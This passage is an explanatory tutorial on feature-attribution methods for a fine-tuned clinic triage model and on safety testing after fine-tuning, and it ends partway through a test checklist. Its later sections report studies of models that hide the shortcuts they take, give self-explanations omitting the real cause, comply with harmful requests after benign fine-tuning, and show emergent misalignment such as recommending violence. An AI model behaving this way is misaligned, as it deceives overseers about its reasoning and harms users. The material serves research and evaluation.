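Occlusion removes one part at a time from the full input. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered different portions of an image with a grey square and monitored the classifier's output. Here "chest pain" scores 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 and "mild" scores 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. A nurse might object to the score for "mild", because chest pain can be serious even when it is mild.

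The two scores add up to 0.35, but the two phrases together raise urgency by 0.50. Alone, "chest pain" adds 0.70 and "mild" subtracts 0.05, for a total of 0.65. The interaction between them subtracts another 0.15. Occlusion includes the full 0.15 in each phrase's score, so it counts the interaction twice.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, split it equally. The engineer adds the phrases one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. If $M$ is the number of parts, $S$ is any set of the other parts and $f(S)$ is the model's score when only those parts are present, the value of part $i$ is

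$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

With two phrases there are only two orders:

$$\phi_{\text{chest pain}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.80-0.10) + (0.60-0.05)\bigr] = 0.625$$

$$\phi_{\text{mild}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.05-0.10) + (0.60-0.80)\bigr] = -0.125$$

These do add up to 0.50. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that, among explanations that consist of a constant plus one number for each part present, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the numbers add up to the model's output, an absent part gets zero, and a part's number never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes more.

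Occlusion's 0.55 is still the right answer to the question of what would happen if the patient had left out "chest pain". But occlusion can fail badly when one part of a message makes another redundant. If a message scores 0.90 with "swollen tongue", "can't breathe" or both, and 0.10 with neither, occlusion gives each phrase zero, while each has a Shapley value of 0.40.

Shapley values are slow to compute exactly because the model must be run on every combination of words or phrases. Ten phrases need 1,024 runs and 40 words would need over a trillion, so programs estimate the values from a sample of combinations. Programs also need a rule for representing an absent word or phrase, such as deleting it or replacing it with typical text, and different rules give different values.

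Four years before CheckList, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It makes many copies of the message with random words missing, records the model's score $f(z)$ for each copy $z$, and looks for a weighted sum $g$ that predicts those scores. It does so by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

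The factor $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original message $x$. A limit on the number of words keeps the explanation readable.

Suppose the engineer gives the full message a factor of 1, the versions with one phrase missing 0.5 and the version with neither 0.1. The best fit is then

$$g = 0.20 + 0.58\,[\text{chest pain}] - 0.17\,[\text{mild}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if not. Both weights lie between the occlusion scores and the Shapley values. If the version with neither phrase counted for nothing, LIME would reproduce the occlusion scores exactly. Lundberg and Lee found the factors that make it reproduce the Shapley values, which force $g$ to match the model on both the full and the empty message. The three methods can therefore disagree about a message while using exactly the same four scores.

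LIME can also give different explanations for the same prediction each time it is run. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's random sampling makes its explanations uncertain. The engineer should run it with a few seeds and keep only the words that score highly every time.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, leaves the message alone. It starts with the output score for one label and works backwards. Each neuron divides the relevance it has received among its inputs, in proportion to what each contributed. A common rule, written out in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, is

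$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\bigr)}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributed to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 0.6, and its three inputs contributed 2, 1 and −1, a total of 2. With $\varepsilon = 0$, they receive 0.6, 0.3 and −0.3, which still add up to 0.6. The same is true at every layer, so the word scores add up to the label's score, as *What is relevant in a text document?* explains for text classifiers. $\varepsilon$ prevents division by numbers close to zero, but it absorbs some relevance. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the inputs receive only 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2.

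One backward pass scores every token, which takes much less compute than running the model on thousands of copies. But the engineer needs the full weights and has to choose among several rules.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) argues that tools such as LIME show where a model attended but don't identify the component responsible or establish causation. It is right about the component, which matters to a developer who wants to repair the network itself. Its claim about causation is too broad for methods that remove part of the input, because when the engineer deletes "mild" and the score rises by 0.20, the deletion caused the rise.

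### Shortcuts that explanations have exposed

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages in an atheism newsgroup from messages about Christianity. The classifier was right on 94.0% of held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group.

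On websites about the two subjects, the same classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many such words, did worse on the held-out messages (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%). They then showed explanations from both versions to online workers who were not machine learning experts. Most of the workers picked the second version, even though its held-out score was lower.

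In another experiment, they built an adapted model by training a simple classifier on features from a frozen, pre-trained image network to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used only 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Being asked the same questions again may have made some students suspicious, but that probably doesn't account for such a large change.

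Nobody at the clinic can read 1,000 explanations, so the choice of messages matters. Ribeiro and colleagues first work out how important each word is across all the explanations. They then repeatedly choose the message that adds the most important words not yet covered. Workers who saw messages chosen this way were much better at picking the right classifier than those who saw random ones. A nurse with time for 20 explanations would be more likely to come across the phone line by using this method.

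### Deleting the highest-scored words

If an explanation is faithful, deleting the words it scores highest should change the model's output more than deleting other words. In the clinic, the engineer takes 200 messages that the model labelled urgent and deletes the three highest-scored words from each. The average urgency score falls from 0.91 to 0.38. Deleting three random words instead lowers it only to 0.87. These numbers are invented too. The random deletions are needed for comparison, because deleting any words may lower the score.

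The result supports the explanation, but deleting words produces text that patients don't write, and the test is partly circular. Occlusion ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers the score, so it is bound to do well on a test that deletes a single word. Replacing the words with others that fit the sentence would be a more independent check.

Ribeiro and colleagues had a better standard of comparison because they used models simple enough that the right answer was known. They trained classifiers that could use at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. But no such list of the words used exists for a language model with billions of weights.

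In a test called remove and retrain, researchers delete from the training data the features that an explanation method scored highest, train a new model on what is left, and measure its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on inputs with features missing, a fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted features were useful. When Hooker and others introduced this test in 2019, many popular explanation methods did no better than choosing features at random.

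Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that the test was at fault. If applied to the clinic's messages, it would delete words that counted towards urgency, such as "chest pain", from urgent messages, but leave words that counted against it, such as "mild". It would delete "mild" from the other messages and leave "chest pain". The new model could then learn the opposite rule, that "mild" means urgent, and remain accurate. This opposite rule may be more reliable when the explanation is better.

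Cai and colleagues therefore keep the highest-scored features and delete the rest. They retrain only the output layer, using a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the usual number of passes. This makes the test about 100 times faster than full retraining, which would make it practical for a clinic.

Their results depended heavily on the type of network. They tested integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and measured how much more useful its high-scored features were than its low-scored ones. It reached 21.5 for an older kind of image network but only 3.3 for a transformer, which most language models use. A version that adds random noise along the path reached 30 for both. A developer should therefore test an explanation method on the kind of model they have. One weakness of the study is that Cai and colleagues judged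 their test partly by whether it ranked the methods as theory predicts, which assumes that the theory is right.

### Randomising the weights

A much simpler check tests only whether the explanation depends on the model at all. The engineer replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, recomputes the explanation and compares it with the original, then does the same with the next layer down, and so on. This erases what those layers learned, so if the explanation still looks the same, it can't have been describing what they learned.

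Julius Adebayo and others introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Some methods failed it, including guided backpropagation, which outlined the objects in an image like an edge detector, regardless of what the model had learned.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with more methods on a pre-trained image network. Guided backpropagation failed again, as did several related methods, including one variant of relevance propagation. Their explanations hardly changed when the upper layers were random. This is a particular problem for adapted models, because the upper layers tend to specialise most during fine-tuning. A method that is insensitive to those layers could miss much of what the model learned from the developer's own data.

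### Which planted faults did explanations reveal?

Adebayo and colleagues also planted other faults and asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw images of dogs with the model's predictions and an explanation of each, then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale.

| Planted fault | What the explanations showed | How the testers reacted |
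|---|---|---|
| A background that gave away the answer | Emphasis on the background | Unsure, with median ratings of 2 or 3 |
| Wrong labels on 10% of the training images | Much the same as with correct labels | Rejected the model because of its wrong predictions |
| Random weights in the upper layers | No change with some methods | Rejected it, again because of the predictions |
| Images unlike the training data | Often similar in appearance to those of a model trained on such images | Rejected it for the same reason |

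The first fault is the most similar to the clinic's. The researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting model could tell the two backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. All the methods gave weight to the background. Most testers noticed that the explanation highlighted something unexpected, but they rejected this model less firmly than the others.

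The testers knew what dogs look like, so they could judge the predictions directly. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might behave differently in an unfamiliar field, but nurses can judge predictions about symptoms just as easily. The clinic should therefore agree on a rule in advance, such as running an altered-input test whenever an irrelevant phrase scores highly in ten or more messages.

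In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran a more demanding test of whether explanations could help to pick out a model's false positives. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and used them at another American hospital and at two in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Between 47% and 66% of the positive answers were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

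Most of the explanations were heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight a network's activation maps. For each heatmap, the researchers divided the share of the highlighting that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered. A low value suggests that the network was using other parts of the image, such as the corner of the film.

Both networks' heatmaps passed the randomisation test, but at the first hospital the heatmap measure was almost useless for telling right positive answers from wrong ones. Its AUROCs were 0.48 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The distance between the model's score and its decision threshold, a simple measure of confidence, had AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector based on confidence improved its AUROC by at most 0.011, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals. Explanations from LIME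 and Shapley values gave broadly similar results on a smaller set of images.

For one network, the relationship reversed. At the American hospital where it was trained, answers with more highlighting on the chest were slightly more often wrong, once confidence was taken into account, but in Hanoi they were more often right. A rule a developer fitted at the American hospital would therefore have made error detection worse in Hanoi.

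The measure is crude, because a heatmap can fall entirely on the chest and still highlight the wrong organ. The study also concerns single decisions, whereas the newsgroup and wolf examples concerned a pattern across the model's decisions, which is easier to find. For the clinic, this suggests using explanations to look for shortcuts across many messages and using the model's confidence to decide which individual messages a nurse should check.

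Comparing heatmaps with human experts' judgments can't establish whether the heatmaps are faithful to the model. On one set of X-rays, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with the other. When radiologists marked a single point, they hit the area 88.8% of the time. Either the networks relied on other evidence or the heatmaps misrepresented them. *CheXthought* (2026) reports a similarly ambiguous result. Training a model on where radiologists look did not bring its heatmaps closer to theirs, and the average correlation fell from 0.083 to −0.004.

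### How fine-tuning changes explanations

An explanation faithful to the base model may be false of the adapted one. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence*, studied this in three image networks pre-trained on ImageNet and adapted to sort chest X-rays into five groups: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They first trained only a new output layer and then unfroze further layers. The explanations continued to highlight about the same general area of the X-rays, but the detailed pattern of highlighting changed by an amount that depended on the network.

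Their follow-up paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (July 2026), gives the figures. To make sure that the changes didn't simply reflect corrected mistakes, they used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after the layers were unfrozen. They turned each heatmap into a highlighted region and measured how far the two regions overlapped:

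$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area highlighted both before and after}}{\text{area highlighted before, after or both}}$$

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are both related to Grad-CAM. InceptionV3's explanations are more stable than DenseNet201's under one method and less stable under the other, although the networks are the same. For InceptionV3 on COVID-19 images, the overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the method or trying at least two.

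That is sensible advice, but stability isn't necessarily good. Fine-tuning is supposed to change what a model uses, so a faithful explanation should change too. It would also help to compare heatmaps from two fine-tuning runs that differ only in random seed. Without that comparison, a developer can't tell how much of the change comes from the new data.

Explanations can also stay the same while a model gets much worse. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) examined methods that adjust a model during use, without new labels. One method, T3A, left the explanations unchanged on the study's stability scale, but AUC fell by 0.134 and calibration error rose by 0.199.

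For text, Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, followed explanations during fine-tuning itself. He fine-tuned two small language models for five passes through the data and scored the words of 500 held-out texts after each pass. The drift between one pass and the next is

$$D_t = 1 - \text{average rank correlation between the word scores after passes } t-1 \text{ and } t$$

A drift of zero means the words kept the same order of importance. Dhayalkar proposes stopping at the first pass $t$ for which the average of $D_t$ and $D_{t+1}$ is no higher than the median drift of the whole run. Every run met this criterion at pass 3, which he presents as evidence that explanations settle early.

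The rule gives pass 3 whenever drift falls steadily over five passes. Suppose the drift is 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 for passes 2 to 5, so the median is 0.15. The average for passes 2 and 3 is 0.30, which is above the median, but the average for passes 3 and 4 is 0.15, which equals the median and so qualifies. Any other falling series gives the same answer, so the finding is little help in determining when a model's evidence settles.

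In a second, more useful experiment, Dhayalkar added a marker that revealed the correct label to 80% of the training texts, and tracked what share of the total word score went to the marker. This share peaked around pass 3, while accuracy on clean texts remained fairly high. On one task, one model's best accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 88.9% when he trained it without markers. A developer who didn't know about the marker would have had no clean run for comparison and might have been satisfied with 84.6%. The clinic could track the phone line the same way, but only because it already suspects the line.

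Even light adaptation can change a model's explanations. In *Intriguing Properties of Visual-Language Model Explanations*, Agarwal (2023) compared two ways of using the image model CLIP. One matched each picture with captions such as "a photo of a doctor" and needed no training. The other, which he calls fine-tuned, added a new output layer to the frozen features. The new layer raised accuracy from 58.7% to 78.3% on car models and from 92.7% to 95.8% on occupations.

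However, the explanations seemed to get worse. In deletion tests, those for the untrained version scored 18.5% better on cars and 5.4% better on occupations. When Agarwal covered people's faces with a black patch, the strongest highlighting fell on the patch for 20% of women and 29% of men with the new output layer, compared with 13% and 21% without it. The features were identical in both versions, so the difference must come from the new layer or the explanation method. The method could be responsible because it used a similarity score for one version and a probability for the other, and these change differently when part of an image is removed. A developer can reduce this problem by explaining the same kind of output for both models.

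Fine-tuning almost certainly changed how the clinic's model responds to the phone line. When the engineer added the line to 300 messages, 19 labels flipped in the adapted model but not in the base model. For those 19 messages, a faithful method should give the line a large score, positive or negative, in the adapted model and a much smaller one in the base. Suppose LIME ranks the line among the three most important parts in 17 of the 19 messages for the adapted model and in one for the base, while a gradient method does so in 15 and 13. The gradient method is probably responding to something about the line itself, such as its position at the end, and the engineer should stop using it for this purpose. Occlusion passes this test automatically, because the engineer found the 19 messages by comparing the model's labels with and without the line.

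### The model's own stated reasons

A language model can also generate a written explanation of its label. This requires only text access, and a nurse can read the explanation without training. But the explanation is just more output from the same model, so it may not describe how the model arrived at its label. A feature attribution, by contrast, is calculated from the model's behaviour or weights.

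If the clinic asks the model why it labelled a message urgent, the model will probably answer that the patient reports chest pain. It generates this answer by predicting what text is likely to come next, and people who call a message urgent usually mention symptoms. It could well give the same answer if the phone line had been the deciding factor.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The label can then depend on both this reasoning and the original message, so a phrase in the message can influence the label without appearing in the reasoning. The engineer can test how much the reasoning matters by changing it, say from "the pain is getting worse" to "the pain has gone", and letting the model continue from the edited text. If the label never changes, the reasoning probably had little effect on it.

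The engineer can also check for omissions. Suppose the clinic has the adapted model write a short reason for its label on each of the 21 messages whose label flipped when the phone line was added, and none of the reasons mentions the line. All 21 reasons are then incomplete, even if they are medically sound. This check avoids the problem that Herrewijnen and colleagues found with deletion tests, because the engineer already knows what made the label change.

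Developers can accidentally make omissions more common. Google (October 2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting round the task) was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

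This was one accidental run with one developer's model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. But the same mechanism could easily arise in a clinic. Suppose the nurses rate the model's reasons, and the engineer fine-tunes it on the ones they like best. Nurses will prefer reasons that mention symptoms over one that mentions a phone, so the model may learn to leave the phone out while continuing to use it. The engineer should keep the nurses' ratings of reasons out of the training data. If the model writes that a patient seems well enough to be using a phone, the clinic has a new feature to test, but it still has to run that test even if the model never mentions phones.

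## Testing for harmful behaviour outside the task

The clinic's 1,000 held-out messages come from patients who want medical help. None of these patients asks how to hurt somebody, so the model never has a reason to refuse. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests could still label 940 of the messages correctly. Explanations of those labels wouldn't reveal that it had stopped refusing.

How much this matters depends on who sees the model's text. If the clinic's software reads only the probabilities of the two labels, the worst the model can do is give a wrong label. To extend the invented example, suppose the nurses also want the model to draft replies to patients. A patient could then ask how to forge a prescription, and the draft might explain how.

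Fine-tuning can change a model's ability and its safety by very different amounts. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) measured both in models that take spoken input. After fine-tuning on harmless questions, Kimi-Audio's accuracy on a reasoning test fell by 5.3 points, but the share of harmful requests it complied with rose by 53 points. A developer who reran only the reasoning test would have missed the increase in harmful compliance.

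Medical fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety improved in one medical model, UltraMedical, and got worse in three others, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. The clinic has to test its own model because it can't predict which change fine-tuning will cause.

### How harmless data can weaken refusals

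*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat after fine-tuning them on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of harmful instructions that got a harmful reply rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect. Both models are long obsolete, but later studies have found the same problem in newer ones.

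Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals in both models and with every dataset. A test that covers only one kind of harm could easily miss this weakening.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, probably because models learn about harmful subjects in pre-training and learn to refuse only later. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, compared a model's internal activations before and after such fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still recognised harmful requests internally but no longer reliably refused them. Its accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, while refusals collapsed. A few safety examples restored refusals, which suggests that the model had kept the relevant knowledge.

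*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) comes closest to the clinic's situation. Paramkusham used LoRA to adapt three small models to medical, legal or financial questions, with three seeds each, and gave them 200 harmful requests. Gemma 2 2B failed to refuse 1.5% of the requests before medical training and 11.8% afterwards. For Llama 3.2 1B, the share rose from 8.5% to 13.3%. Legal training raised the share by less than two percentage points in either model.

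The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before fine-tuning, so the test could not have detected a drop in refusals. A developer who sees no change after fine-tuning should check that the base model refused some of the requests.

### How far safety scores move by chance

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much a safety score depends on choices that developers might consider unimportant. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, with five random seeds, and saved each model after each of five passes through the data. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and tested some models five times without changing them. Each test used 440 requests from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse. The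 score was the share that the model fulfilled.

Fine-tuning raised the score in every case, but by varying amounts. After four passes through Dolly, two versions of Llama that differed only in their seed scored 0.73 and 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Some of that difference may come from the random choice of words, because this test used a temperature of 0.7.

Results also varied more across repeated tests of the same fine-tuned model than of its base. One model rebuked the user in one run for asking it to insult Asian students, and wrote the insults in another. A higher temperature raised the Llama models' average score but had no visible effect on Mistral's. Because the ranges overlapped, a researcher using a single seed could have reached the opposite conclusion about Llama.

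As a control, Fraser and colleagues also kept the questions from both datasets but replaced the answers with ones Llama had written itself. Fine-tuning on these raised the score far less, so the new content or style of the answers probably does more damage than the training process itself. The clinic's training answers are single labels, which look nothing like the base model's usual replies, so the clinic can't assume its model will avoid this damage.

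### When a one-letter answer counts as unsafe

A developer normally picks the fine-tuning settings that give the best results on the task. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that safety studies should do the same. Otherwise the choice of settings is arbitrary, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about safety or compare remedies.

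They fine-tuned four models, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family, on five harmless datasets. One was Alpaca, and the other four had answers a program could check: GSM8k (school mathematics problems), Science10k (science questions answered with reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). For each model and dataset they tried four LoRA settings, with a rank of 16 or 64 applied to either a few parts of each layer or nearly all of it. Each run made five passes over the data, giving one fine-tuned version per pass and 400 in total.

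Each version received 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources. Two judge models graded the replies, Llama Guard 3 for harmfulness and the SORRY-Bench judge for compliance with the request.

Accuracy on the task mostly kept rising with further passes. Harmfulness, as graded by Llama Guard, generally rose during the first two passes and then fell. By the last pass, only the smallest model, Llama 1B, was more harmful on average than before fine-tuning. The two 8B models were back near their starting points, and Qwen 4B had become safer.

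The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard marked as harmful, for the most accurate version of each model.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8k | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| ARC | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| BoolQ | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

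The two large figures for ARC are mostly a measurement error. The correct answer to every ARC question is a single letter, and the fine-tuned Qwen models also replied to safety prompts with single letters, many of which Llama Guard marked as unsafe. Similarly, a version of Llama 8B trained on BoolQ answered "FALSE" to a request for help with destroying the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard marked that as unsafe too. Such answers don't help anyone commit a crime, but they would be useless to a patient.

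The task test did not reveal this problem. Qwen 4B's accuracy on ARC rose from 78.2% to 86.9%, even though the model could no longer hold a normal conversation. The clinic's model has learned to answer with one of two labels, so it could well answer "not urgent" when asked for a forged prescription.

To find such cases, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured the perplexity of each reply, which is high when another language model finds the text surprising. For a reply of $N$ tokens it is

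$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

If the other model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Versions of Qwen 4B with higher perplexity tended to get worse safety scores from Llama Guard. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity next to safety scores. Perplexity is only a rough check, because a fluent reply about the wrong subject also has low perplexity.

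The choice of prompts also affected whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model safer or more dangerous. After training on GSM8k, Llama 8B was much less harmful than its base model on the SORRY-Bench prompts but more harmful on a set of 500 prompts chosen for their clear harmful intent.

The two judges also disagreed. In models trained on Alpaca, compliance was generally more common than harm, since a model can answer a bad request with something harmless. For Llama 1B, the two scores often moved in opposite directions. Harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes while compliance rose. Fraser and colleagues used the compliance judge, which may partly explain why they never saw safety recover with more passes. The two studies also trained their models at different speeds.

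### Other ways in which graders go wrong

Simple programs can also misclassify replies. Paramkusham counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of 24 phrases, such as "I cannot". The first version of his program matched only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals that spelled "can't" with a curly one. It reported that Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse 70% of harmful requests after legal training, but the correct figure was 10%.

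Misalignment rates measured with judge models depend on arbitrary cut-offs. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded one fixed set of replies in several ways and found that between 3.7% and 12.9% counted as misaligned, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. Two developers could therefore report rates that differ more than threefold for models that behave identically.

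High agreement between a benchmark's grading and human judgment is reassuring only if the benchmark itself is sound. Gupta and colleagues examined a deception benchmark whose developers reported 97.1% agreement, and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide whether a reply was deceptive.

A second judge from a different company helps because it probably has different weaknesses. A person should read the replies on which the two judges disagree. They should also read a sample of the replies on which the judges agree, since both might mark a bare "FALSE" as unsafe.

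### Emergent misalignment

The failures described so far all began with a harmful request. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions on unrelated topics. They called this emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, it sometimes recommended violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it.

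How often a model gives misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower rate better indicates how often an ordinary user would see such an answer.

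*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts a reply as emergent misalignment only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the fine-tuning data. If a model trained on risky financial advice suggests a reckless investment, the reply doesn't count, because the model is only doing what it learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that a judge may give a jumble of words a low alignment score. Without the coherence requirement, the misalignment rate would then rise whenever a model became less fluent.

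### Which models and data produce it

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated the training with a second seed for the open-weight models. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentence openings. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both above 200 billion parameters, showed it with both seeds. Three showed it with one seed, and the other seven did not show it with either. The effect tended to be larger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67).

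The misalignment also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, the developer could have stopped training before it appeared, when the model had already learned at least 90% of the task. Stopping early did not work for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned on the same sentences, and so early that stopping in time would have left much more of the task unlearned. This is partly because some of the sentences concerned people's safety, a subject close to the training data.

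Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size. In November 2026 they published results for eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. Two judges graded replies to 3,202 prompts about eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. If a behaviour occurs at a rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, the shift is

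$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

The shift is the rise in the rate of harmful behaviour divided by the largest rise possible. A rise from 50% to 70% (0.2 / 0.5) and a rise from 0% to 40% (0.4 / 1) both give 0.4, so the raw rates are worth reporting as well. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, had the second-largest shift, at 0.306.

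The results at both extremes call for some caution. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so part of its shift may reflect a loss of competence. LoRA could change fewer parts of the network in Qwen3.8-27B than in the other models, which might have limited that model's shift. Domingues and colleagues used only one seed per combination.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation comes mainly from models above 200 billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues tested none that large. The studies also used different training data. On the eight original questions, Domingues and colleagues' models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 0% of the time, which agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's results for smaller models. Other datasets, such as bad financial advice, had a clear effect on the same models. Small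 models can therefore still be unsafe if their training data contains bad advice.

However, a model can score zero on the eight questions even though its behaviour has changed. The models trained on insecure code still had an average shift of 0.18 for discrimination. When Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

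Other work from 2026 suggests that the effect is fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned again. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varied between questions and that the model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear.

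Harmless training data can also produce some harmful behaviour outside the task. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular tastes in art and another on answers about excrement. Judges rated 5.9% of the first model's coherent replies and 4.5% of the second's as misaligned. These rates are close to the 6% for GPT-4o on the 48 fixed questions, although the models and grading differed. A developer who finds a 5% rate therefore can't conclude that the model learned anything malicious from its training data.

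The clinic's training data is labelled honestly, so emergent misalignment is less likely than weakened refusals. Emergent misalignment would become more likely if the engineer used old correspondence containing careless advice to train the model to draft replies. Nurses should read the correspondence before the engineer uses it.

### A safety test for the clinic

The engineer can build a test from these findings in an afternoon or two, mostly from public prompts.

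1. Collect 400 harmful requests from at least two public sources and add some that a clinic might receive, such as requests to forge a prescription. Add 100 innocent questions on unrelated topics to look for emergent misalignment.
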